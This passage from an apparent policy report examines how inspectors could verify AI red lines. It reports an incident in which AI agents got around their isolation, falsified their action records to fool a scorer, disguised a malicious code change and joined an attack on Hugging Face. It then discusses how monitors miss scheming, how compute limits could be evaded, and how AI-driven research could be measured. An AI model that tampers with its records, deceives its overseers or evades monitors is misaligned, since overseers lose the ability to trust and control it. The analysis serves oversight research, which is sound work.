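- At least 20% showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small trials.

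Investigators needed the agents' reasoning to establish motive. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they wrote openly about finding another way to pass. They wrongly assumed that the scorer would read the record of their actions. They made little effort to disguise their reasoning, perhaps because OpenAI tries to avoid grading it in training. If so, that practice preserved the evidence that investigators later needed most.

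Whether this was deception in the sense of the Beijing red line is debatable. In the cases the investigators saw, agents discussed altering records to fool an automated scorer, not a person. But people rely on the scorer to learn what a model can do, so fooling it would also have misled the model's designers. At least one agent acted against people more directly, by giving a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description.

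The records gave an unusually direct view of what agents do when their actions have real effects. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack got under way, more than 90% joined in. This isn't the models' general rate of misconduct, because agents with impossible tasks were more likely to find the board. One agent judged the activity malicious and refused, according to an extract quoted in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

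### What the investigators could not establish

OpenAI set the dates and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. An inspector enforcing a propensity line would want to know all three. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full inquiry should try to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months.

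The investigators also could not run new tests on the research model that was mainly responsible, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. An inspector would normally rerun a task with one thing changed to distinguish between possible motives.

To check how complete their records were, the investigators chose 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages on the board, though parts of many transcripts were missing. They saw no falsification beyond small trials but could not rule out a subtler kind. OpenAI had reported that agents broke into more of its systems after the period under study, but the investigators had no transcripts from that time.

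The investigators' dependence on AI to read the material is harder to dismiss. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. Its summary of the case with the harmless-sounding description did not make the deception clear. Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying, but they were "not confident" that they would have noticed if it had.

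OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report and limited the number of direct quotations from agents' reasoning. The investigators said that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They also admitted that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some decisions about wording and redaction. One reader in the online discussion contrasted the terms with those of America's NTSB, which investigates air crashes, and suggested requiring companies to submit to inquiries after serious incidents.

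### Apollo's four claims

Evidence is easier to judge when the developer has to state what the evidence is supposed to prove. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that align or control it or its successors. Apollo thinks a developer must be able to make these claims confidently before continuing to build frontier models. Its pilot at OpenAI examines the same four areas.

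| The developer's claim | What would refute it | Why it is hard to support |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | A training task on which subversion scored better than honest work | There are too many tasks and graders to check them all |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | One convincing attempt in a sound test | The model may recognise the tests |
| No model attempted subversion in internal use | One attempt in the logs | It needs complete logs and monitors that miss nothing |
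| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | A case that the monitors missed | It covers methods of concealment nobody has seen |

The claims cover only subversion, so a model could satisfy all of them and still deceive its customers. The Hugging Face case shows how they would work in practice. The agents got around their isolation from one another, which was a means of controlling them. That looks like subversion, whatever their motive, but a developer could reply that the agents were being tested, not used internally. A rule based on the third claim would have to cover tests as well as internal use.

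The first claim would also be in doubt. OpenAI has said that agents used unauthorised message boards during training from May, and one of its researchers told the investigators that agents had been trained to cooperate in some cases. If agents that used those boards got better scores, training rewarded the behaviour. This question was outside the investigation's scope, but the company's records might contain the answer.

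The second claim is easier to test than to rely on. On 9 July, in the same week as the attack, Apollo Research reported finding no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison. That may well be true, and the attack doesn't refute it, but a red line depends on whether the model itself is acceptable, not on how it compares with others.

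The last two claims are the hardest to support, and the third depends on the fourth. Suppose the logs cover everything a model did and the monitors have flagged no attempt at subversion. If they catch each attempt with probability *d*, the chance that they missed all of *k* attempts is:

(1 − d)ᵏ

If the monitors have a 90% chance of catching each attempt (*d* = 90%), they would miss two attempts only 1% of the time, so a clean log means there was probably at most one. If *d* is 30%, they would miss all of eight attempts nearly 6% of the time, so a clean log doesn't rule out eight attempts by the usual 5% standard. If *d* is unknown, we can't tell how many attempts a clean log rules out.

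An inspector can estimate *d* by planting examples of subversive reasoning and counting how many the monitors catch. The estimate covers only the kinds of subversion that somebody thought to plant. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, therefore ask separately whether monitors cover every internal use of a model, whether they can detect an agent operating outside its developer's control, and whether they can be trusted. The last question matters because developers often build monitors from their own models.

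### Do several weak sources add up?

An inspector could combine several mediocre checks into a very good one if the checks fail independently. For example, if each of four checks misses 30% of deceptive models, a deceptive model would have a 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, chance of escaping all four.

But some models may be able to defeat every check. Let *c* be the share of deceptive models that can do this, and let each of *n* checks miss the others with probability *m*. The chance that all the checks fail is:

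c + (1 − c)mⁿ

If *c* is 10% and *m* is 22%, each check still misses about 30% of deceptive models overall. The chance that all four miss a deceptive model is now about 10%, and adding more checks of the same kind cannot bring it below 10%.

A very capable schemer could make several checks fail at once. Apollo Research's *Science of Scheming* describes a model that pursues other aims while passing evaluations and following instructions when monitored. If it could also keep those aims out of its written reasoning, the behavioural tests, the logs and the reasoning would all show no sign of deception. Flawed training could have a similar effect without any hidden plan if it rewarded models for seeming honest in both their answers and their reasoning.

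An inspector can also overestimate the strength of the case against a developer by counting indicators with a shared cause as separate proof. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions and points out that one failure can show up on several indicators.

Combining several sources of evidence helps most when they would fail for different reasons. Training records complement behavioural tests well because the training software writes them, and a model can't change them by behaving well. This holds only while AI agents can't access the systems that store the records. Probes of a model's internals may help where its written reasoning is uninformative, though the inspector should check that researchers didn't fit them to the same examples the developer used in training. The inspector should also avoid using a model to analyse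 its own conduct, or at least have an unrelated model and a person review a sample.

A dishonest developer could supply false versions of all four. Outside records are the best check on that. Hugging Face published its own account of the attack, and the date it gives for cutting off the agents' access matches the transcripts OpenAI provided. If a deception took place entirely inside one company, an inspector would have no second account to compare.

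## Can an inspector verify limits on large training runs?

A rule such as "no training run above a set size" is a process line, and breaking it leaves a clear physical trace. A large run uses thousands of specialised chips for months, and outsiders can see the buildings, track the chip sales and measure the electricity. It is much harder to determine what the chips were computing, especially when they belong to a rival state.

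### How large is the footprint?

Developers measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 of them, which makes a convenient figure for an imaginary limit. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so the developer needs:

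10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, the site needs about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes.

More recent chips each perform perhaps 10^15 useful operations a second and draw about 2 kilowatts. Developers rarely publish the size of their biggest runs, so the last row of the table uses 10^27 operations as a round number for the largest current runs.

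| Run | Useful operations per chip per second | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 4 × 10^14 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10^15 | 11,600 | 23 megawatts |
| 10^27 FLOP | 10^15 | 116,000 | 230 megawatts |

A fixed limit gets easier to break in secret with each generation of chips. A violator could also use fewer chips over a longer period, since 2,000 recent chips would reach 10^26 operations in about 19 months.

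*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could oversee work that uses thousands of chips for several months. It proposes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, taps on the network cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. If states built the layers fully, each could verify compliance on its own, so a violator would have to defeat all six.

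### Finding and counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of hoping to spot secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, so there are few places to watch, while a hidden data centre may look like any other warehouse. The basic sum resembles the one for nuclear material:

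unaccounted chips = chips made or imported − chips at declared sites − chips scrapped or exported

Small errors in chip records could hide a large training run. If a country has 5 million recent chips and 0.5% of them are missing from the records, those 25,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 46 days. The records therefore have to be very accurate, and smuggling has to be rare.

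Inspectors can also look for the data centers themselves. Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods by how much access they need. Those that need the least, such as satellite images and energy monitoring, require little or no help from the suspected country. These methods can reveal a 230-megawatt site much more easily than a 23-megawatt one. Baker and colleagues use satellite images only to supplement their six layers of verification because the images are less robust evidence.

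Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can visit, count them and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments allowed it. Chips might eventually report their own location, which would reduce the need for visits. A trusted server would send a chip a message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of less than 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than about 1,000 kilometres away. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted that key could reply from somewhere else.

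### Working out what the chips did

The inspector now knows that a company has, say, 100,000 recent chips. Over 100 days, those chips provide 10 million chip-days of work, and a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 1.16 million. The inspector can rule out such a run by accounting for more than 88% of the chips' time in other ways, because too little time would remain for it. This method, called compute accounting, doesn't require the inspector to understand every job.

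An inspector would naturally start with the company's own logs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company keep a database of its computing jobs, with the hours, chip type, code and data for each, and that an outside auditor check a public summary. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the basic version would not be reliable if companies had a strong motive to cheat, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even then.

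That would be accurate enough for the intended purpose of showing how a company divides its computing between research and customers, but it is less useful for verifying a limit on single runs. At a company with 100,000 chips, a six percent error could hide 6,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in a little over six months. At a company with a million chips, it could hide 60,000, enough for the same run in 19 days.

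The log also has to connect related jobs. If a developer trains a model up to half the limit, saves a checkpoint and resumes under a new name, each job can appear to comply even if the total exceeds the limit. The inspector has to add up all the compute that went into the final weights, including compute used to train any earlier model they were built from.

The inspector can check that a log is true by re-running samples of it. The inspector picks a stretch of training between two checkpoints, repeats it with the declared code and data, and sees whether the result matches the declared second checkpoint. If 1% of the stretches are false, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding a false one.

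Sampling takes little compute, but the results are hard to compare. Chips often add long lists of numbers in a varying order, and rounding then makes two honest runs of the same job differ slightly. Software can fix the order, though this slows the computation somewhat. A violator might also write code and data that reproduce perfectly but conceal what the job was for, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an unsolved problem. Re-running also shows only that the declared jobs happened, so the inspector still needs an independent measure of chip use to detect undeclared ones.

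### Can electricity reveal training?

Sensors could supply that measure without reading any of the company's data. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil around the supply cable to record 23.4 hours of the current flowing to a GPU, the type of chip used for most AI work. The inspector's program learned only from recordings of permitted work, which was idling and inference (running a finished model). It then flagged at least 99.9% of the short recordings of training, including training disguised in five different ways. When training alternated with permitted work, the program caught all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds.

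The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if each of 100,000 chips produced alarms that often, inspectors would get about 270,000 a day. They would have to ignore brief alarms and investigate only persistent ones. A worse weakness is that the operator provides the examples of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector records those examples, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and then miss hidden training without any sign of trouble.

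Measuring a whole building's power use is less reliable. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three ways of recognising training from a data centre's power use, each set to flag only 1% of ordinary inference. All three detected a training run even when unrelated work made up half the load. But they also classified five kinds of non-training load as training in at least 97% of recordings. One was inference with requests arriving in regular pulses, and another was a decoy that copied the rhythm of training without producing a model. Inspectors could therefore wrongly accuse a company because of the timing of its customers' requests. A company that was breaking the limit could also run decoys until inspectors stopped trusting the measurements.

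### A design for rivals who trust nothing

In 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, circulated a plan for checking computing between hostile states. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes that each government works with all its companies to cheat, and that the other government wants to use the inspection to steal secrets. The system works in five steps:

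1. Simple devices tap the cables that carry data into and out of a group of AI servers. They compute hashes, or fingerprints, of the data.
2. The inspecting state receives only the hashes. The owner keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random and demand the data behind them.
4. The owner feeds those data into a sealed room inside its own data centre. Separate computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, check the data against the hashes, re-run the work and screen it for violations.
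5. The computers compare verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree.

The owner cannot alter the data undetected after a challenge, because it would no longer match the hashes. Inspectors would also struggle to smuggle out secrets, because the owner sees everything their devices send.

MIRI's plan is most distinctive in avoiding any chip that both sides must trust. Many earlier proposals depend on one. Scher and Thiergart, for example, favour FlexHEG, a secure processor attached to each AI chip, with an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Cankaya doubts that rivals could be sure such a processor had not been sabotaged. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without altering its circuit layout. Nuclear inspectors spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides would accept,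 with little success beyond very simple devices. Under MIRI's plan, both sides need to inspect only parts such as glass fibres and one-way optical links, which contain no logic to corrupt.

The system doesn't have to catch everything. Cankaya argues that a state that wants to stay undetected will hold back when:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If a state would lose ten times as much by being caught as it would gain by breaking the limit, any chance of detection above 10% is enough to deter it. Deterrence works well for small violations, but badly if a government believes that one successful training run would give it a decisive advantage.

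Cankaya's goals are for the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be ready to install within weeks or months using parts already on sale. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya asks readers to find mistakes in it. The equipment is also harder to use for training than for inference. An inference server exchanges mostly text with the outside world, so a tap on the outer cable captures the relevant traffic. A training run keeps most of its traffic inside the cluster, and the volume is enormous. Inspectors would have to enclose the whole cluster in one monitored perimeter or tap the internal cables, and engineers are still testing whether that is practical.

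*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap of this kind and acknowledges that a tap on the outer cables doesn't directly stop hidden work inside the cluster, though it makes the results harder to get out.

### Proving which model gave an answer

Cryptography may eventually replace the sealed room. In November 2026 Anthropic and university researchers released FlashProve, which produces a mathematical proof that a particular model generated a particular answer. The provider first publishes a commitment that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. Each proof then shows that the answer follows from those weights, without revealing anything about them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify rules on the pace of AI development.

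Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the costs for a model with 400 billion parameters.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Speed of proving on one H100 | About 110 tokens a second |
| Proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds |
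| Computing needed, compared with ordinary use of the model | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

Proving every answer would take too much computing, 72 times as much as producing the answers, but an inspector can check a sample. The provider can record a commitment to every answer, and the inspector can then demand proofs for one in 10,000, which adds about 0.7% to the computing. On a service with ten million requests a day, that means 1,000 proofs. If another model had secretly produced 0.3% of the answers, the inspector would have a 95% chance of noticing within a day.

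Companies that guard their weights need this secrecy. *Sable* (2026), a rival system, makes proofs 6 to 27 times as large and would leak the weights after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits only models whose weights are already public. FlashProve's security proof is machine-checked, but Anthropic doesn't promise that the program matches the mathematics in every detail.

FlashProve can expose a company that serves a model it hasn't declared, but it can't show how much compute went into training that model or what the company's other chips were doing. Nobody has produced a comparable proof for a frontier training run, so the main way to check such a run is still to re-run samples of it.

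### Looking for sites nobody declared

All these methods fail at a data centre the inspectors don't know about. Methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes and interviews, matter most there. Baker and colleagues consider them the closest to ready because they need no new technology.

If 500 people know about a secret project and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is a 92% chance that at least one will report it that year. With 50 people, the chance is 22%. Large projects are therefore harder to keep secret, but the people involved don't really decide independently. A government can recruit the most loyal people, watch everyone involved and threaten their families. Baker and colleagues say that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

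Interviews can reveal contradictions between two engineers' accounts of the same month's work, but trained staff may lie well. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could easily abuse them. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit insiders and break into networks without asking permission. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that these agencies develop ways of monitoring AI computing unilaterally. But their findings are hard to use in public, since a third country can't check a secret source.

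Inspectors would need this evidence for almost any rule on AI development. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can evade even a rule requiring safeguards in the same way, by switching the safeguards off on computers that nobody monitors.

### Why is a rival state harder to inspect than a company?

A government that inspects its own companies can legally demand electricity bills and customs records, protect whistleblowers, and prosecute directors who lie to it. A company would also struggle to build a secret data centre in a country where it needs permits, a grid connection and a bank.

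A state can hide a training run by forging the records, putting the site on a military base and punishing anyone who mentions it. It can also build copies of the inspectors' equipment and practise defeating them in private. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring or controlling AI models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that companies already sell, but the paper found none adequate against a highly capable state.

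Inspection also gives the inspecting state a chance to spy. The machines it wants to examine hold model weights, training methods and possibly military work. Many proposals therefore depend on a small computing centre where both sides can re-run samples safely. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", since each government must believe that the other hasn't hidden anything in the equipment. The risk of spying is greatest at this centre, because a few thousand leaked characters could reveal a valuable training method.

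A hash mismatch could result from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if inspectors treated every fault as a violation, but that a state could blame cheating on faults if they excused some. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch and how many faults to tolerate, and nobody has written such a procedure yet.

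### Spreading, shrinking or disguising a run

A violator could split a large training run across several sites. Three sites with 4,000 recent chips each would together have enough computing power for a 10^26-operation run in 100 days, and methods of training across distant sites are improving. Scher and Thiergart expect a state that breaks a treaty to split its runs this way, and developers who face no limit to keep using a few huge sites. They propose monitoring quite small data centres and tracking the chips themselves, since 12,000 missing chips leave the same gap in the records whether they sit in one place or fifty. This makes inspection more expensive and intrusive, and it fails below some size because inspectors can't track every chip in every university.

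Small hidden clusters are a bigger problem for a low limit than for a high one. A cluster of 1,000 recent chips would need more than three years for a training run of 10^26 operations and about 32 years for one of 10^27. By then, the limit would probably matter less than what everyone else was doing with newer methods. But better algorithms could let the same cluster produce a dangerous model with much less compute, so these long training times become less reassuring over time.

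The most serious objection is that a developer could disguise training as ordinary use. As a defence, Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of about 128 that communicate freely among themselves but have only a low-bandwidth link to the outside, sufficient for text. In conventional training, the groups must keep exchanging updates to the weights. For a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, an uncompressed update is a terabyte, which takes about 28 hours to send at 10 megabytes a second.

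Developers can use reinforcement learning to get around a restriction of chips to inference. Most of the computing goes into generating the model's attempts at its tasks, which looks the same as ordinary use, and the weights change only after a program has scored the attempts. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer that generates attempts on the 95% of its chips that are under inspection and covertly uses the other 5% for the rest of the training. It concludes that current prototypes for restricting chips to inference would probably be ineffective.

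Inspectors could respond by allowing the monitored chips to run only approved weights and re-running samples to check. The hidden chips would then learn from attempts by an outdated model, which should slow the training, though nobody knows by how much. Inspectors could also periodically fill the servers' memory with random data to erase any unapproved weights. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for storage drives.

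The wording of a limit on run size matters just as much. If 95% of a run's computing goes into attempts and the rule counts only the updates, a run of 10^26 operations would count as 5 × 10^24.

A complete ban on new training would be easier to check than a limit on its size, because any training would be a violation. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes that checking the size of permitted training is arguably more technically demanding, but a limit lets some training continue. Developers and governments might therefore accept a limit more readily than a ban.

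### What is ready, and how long would the rest take?

| Step | Usable now | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Sales and customs records, satellite images, electricity data | Chips that report their location securely |
| Count and seal them | Visits, cameras | Reliable tamper-proof enclosures |
| Establish what they computed | Company logs and an auditor with access to the code | Network taps, power sensors, secure centres for re-running work, trustworthy functions on the chip |
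| Look for undeclared sites | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Ways to protect whistleblowers from their own government |

The middle column may be enough to check a limit on very large training runs when a company cooperates with its own government, but it isn't enough between rivals. Baker and colleagues expect that violators will be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

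Estimates of how long that will take depend on money and political will. Scher and Thiergart thought in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That effort has barely begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a hardware developer working on the problem, describes a field still building components and pilots. IFP wants American companies and the government to build a fully verifiable data centre as a demonstration.

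Until new verification tools are ready, governments could rely more on access. Inspectors would need far fewer sensors if they could enter every large data centre and read the code. A cruder option is to turn the machines off, since a site that draws almost no power isn't training anything. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The new tools would allow the data centres to reopen.

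### What would a verified limit leave unknown?

If every step worked, the inspector could state that no run above the limit had taken place on the known chips since monitoring began, and that any hidden chips were probably too few for one. This would not directly show what the models trained within the limit had learned or how they behaved, for example whether one knew a great deal of virology or might mislead its users. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that showing a model used fewer than a given number of operations does not establish that the rule addresses the danger that prompted it. Cankaya goes further and expects that knowing total training compute would not be enough to enforce most of the rules that rival states might want.

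The total also excludes any computing done after training. UK AISI's hacking tests showed how much more a finished model can do with a larger token budget, and that extra computing doesn't count towards the size of the training run. A developer could also train a small model on the answers of a much larger one, possibly built before the limit existed. The inspector's accounts would then correctly show a modest training run.

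## Can an inspector tell when AI research has become a self-improvement loop?

A company could stay within every limit on training compute while its AI systems took over the research that makes each training run more productive. AI Safety Connect and other campaigners want a limit on recursive self-improvement, which would address this directly. But lawmakers would first have to define the self-improvement loop, and they could define it in three ways.

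| Definition | What the line would forbid | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | AI systems changing their successors without human approval | Permissions and logs |
| Share of work | AI doing more than a set share of the research | Logs, time records, staff surveys |
| Speed | Models improving faster than a set rate because of AI | Benchmark trends, training data |

### Where does routine development end?

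In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic described recursive self-improvement as AI systems designing, building and training their own successors "without humans driving each step", as Fortune (2026) put it. This defines the loop by how the work is organized. They said it had not happened yet.

Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, uses a different test: whether a system is "powerful enough that it could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". He estimates at least a 60% chance that such a system will exist by the end of 2028. A red line based on his test would be a capability line, which an inspector would check by testing the model.

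The broadest definition comes from a 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* counts any use of AI that accelerates AI research as automation. That works for studying the subject, but a ban worded that way would cover a program that finishes a programmer's line of code. The workshop's experts also disagreed about whether the use of AI in research was leading to full automation or just continued the use of ordinary software tools.

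Representative Greg Casar's proposal has a similar problem. In November, Casar called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next US Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). If the ban means "no AI that builds better AI", its scope depends heavily on what "builds" means. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, Fortune reports, so under a loose definition Anthropic would already be in violation. If "builds" means that an AI system does everything from the first idea to the finished model, a company could comply by having a person do one small step.

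The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, is trying to draw a line between these extremes. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from a true self-improvement loop, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configurations are a promising place to start because an inspector can examine them. For example, two companies might use the same model to write the same amount of code, but only one might let it start training runs.

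### What is the "self"?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that nobody has said what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. It could be the weights, the weights plus the surrounding software, or a whole group of agents. Salvaggio argues that any self-improvement loop needs a signal that replaces human judgement, such as an automatic score, and that where we draw the system's boundary affects what we think it can do.

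A law that says no AI system may improve itself would leave a loophole. A company could have one model write the training program for a second model, which then does the same for the first. Neither model would have improved itself, but the effect would be the same. The company could even use a rival's model. A workable law would therefore have to name what AI may not change without approval, such as the training code, the data and the program that scores answers.

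Salvaggio also doubts that a loop is close, citing a study from the summer in which AI agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers and the human researchers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but did not change course when an approach had clearly failed. That is evidence against full automation by the models in the study, but it is weaker evidence against a large speedup. METR pointed out in its spring review of an Anthropic risk report that progress could still accelerate enormously if AI carried out all the experiments and people only set the course.

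### Permissions and logs

The definition by arrangement is the easiest to check when a company cooperates. An inspector could list every account that can start a large training run, change how answers are scored in training, or add code to the training program. The inspector could see which accounts belong to AI agents, then pick some changes to the latest model and trace each one to the person who approved it.

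Companies may soon have better records for this purpose. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes a plan to log "all critical AI-development activities" and have AI search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training that conflicts with the company's published principles. But the logs would have to be complete, and they could miss activity on unauthorised channels, such as the message board used by the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

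A bigger weakness is that the log would show a human approval for every change even if nobody had understood any of them. Fortune reports that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. If they spent the same total time on review as before, each line would get about one-eighth as much time.

An inspector could test human review by adding harmless faults to the changes awaiting approval. If reviewers let 18 out of 20 through, human approval is mostly a formality. It is still hard to decide how good a review must be, since people also missed faults before AI wrote the code.

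### How much of the work does AI do?

If a red line limits AI's share of the research work, whether a company has crossed it depends on what the inspector counts. At one company, AI might write 80% of the code, run 95% of the experiments and make none of the decisions about what to study.

The share also doesn't translate directly into speed. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then:

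overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

Suppose coding takes half of researchers' time on a project and AI makes coding ten times faster. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so research speeds up about 1.8 times. Even if coding took no time, research would only double in speed, because the other half of the work would take as long as before.

| Share of the original work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if that work is 10 times faster | Speed-up if it takes no time |
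|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The last column shows why a limit on AI's share would be a poor guide to danger. An increase from 95% to 99% raises the maximum speed-up from 20 times to 100 times, but a difference that small is easily within the error of any time record.

The eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output shows how hard it is to infer research productivity from such figures. Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate from it how much more productive the researchers had become, and noted that some colleagues disagreed with the assumptions. In reply, one reader pointed out that if half the original work was not coding and formed a strict bottleneck, code output could at most double without waste. An eightfold rise therefore means that AI has sped up other work too, that the bottleneck isn't strict, or that each useful result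 now comes with much more code. Another contributor gave an example of the last possibility, in which a team could test more product ideas in code but found good ones about as often as before.

### Why not ask the researchers?

One way to measure AI's contribution to research is to survey the researchers, who know how they spend their days. In February, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace its entry-level researchers. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the survey.

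- The lowest estimate that staff could choose was "<50% chance" that the model would be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 49% would have given the same answer.
- The survey's opening told staff that it was a main input on "ruling out or in" a higher safety level, and one table asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see".
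- Five people at first chose a higher probability. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, but did not do the same with people whose answers suggested less risk.
- Anthropic then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never answered the question directly.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use. It recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

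Better wording would not fix everything, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason for caution about such estimates.

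Staff may also mean different things by the same productivity figure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a fourfold gain should mean AI helps as much as if every employee could do four hours of work in one, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. It called a gain that large very unlikely at the time. A programmer who finishes four times as many coding tasks might also report a fourfold gain, but the overall gain would be much smaller.

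### Anthropic's threshold for speed

Anthropic's policy avoids some of these problems by measuring the result. It treats AI research as dangerously automated in either of two cases. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several parts:

1. **Speed:** "we observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities".
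2. **Baseline:** the comparison is with "both the rate we'd expect and the fastest rate of extended progress" that the company has observed without significant help from AI.
3. **Cause:** the doubling must plausibly be "substantially attributable" to automated research or engineering, and not to other causes such as more staff or computing power.
4. **Direction:** if the trend continues, it "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

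Double the rate means two years of normal progress in one. In the policy's example of a normal year, computing power triples and better methods triple what each unit of computing achieves, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, the gain in a year would be about 9 × 9 = 81 times.

This is much more precise than a ban on "AI that builds better AI", but several terms are still disputable, including the baseline. If models normally gain 10 points a year on some index and now gain 19, the rate is 1.9 times the baseline. If a second analyst puts the normal gain at 9 points, the rate is 2.1 times the baseline, and the company is over the threshold.

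Anthropic has also revised the wording of this threshold twice since February. In July, it specified that a steady or slowing pace of progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that other factors might keep holding the pace back. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

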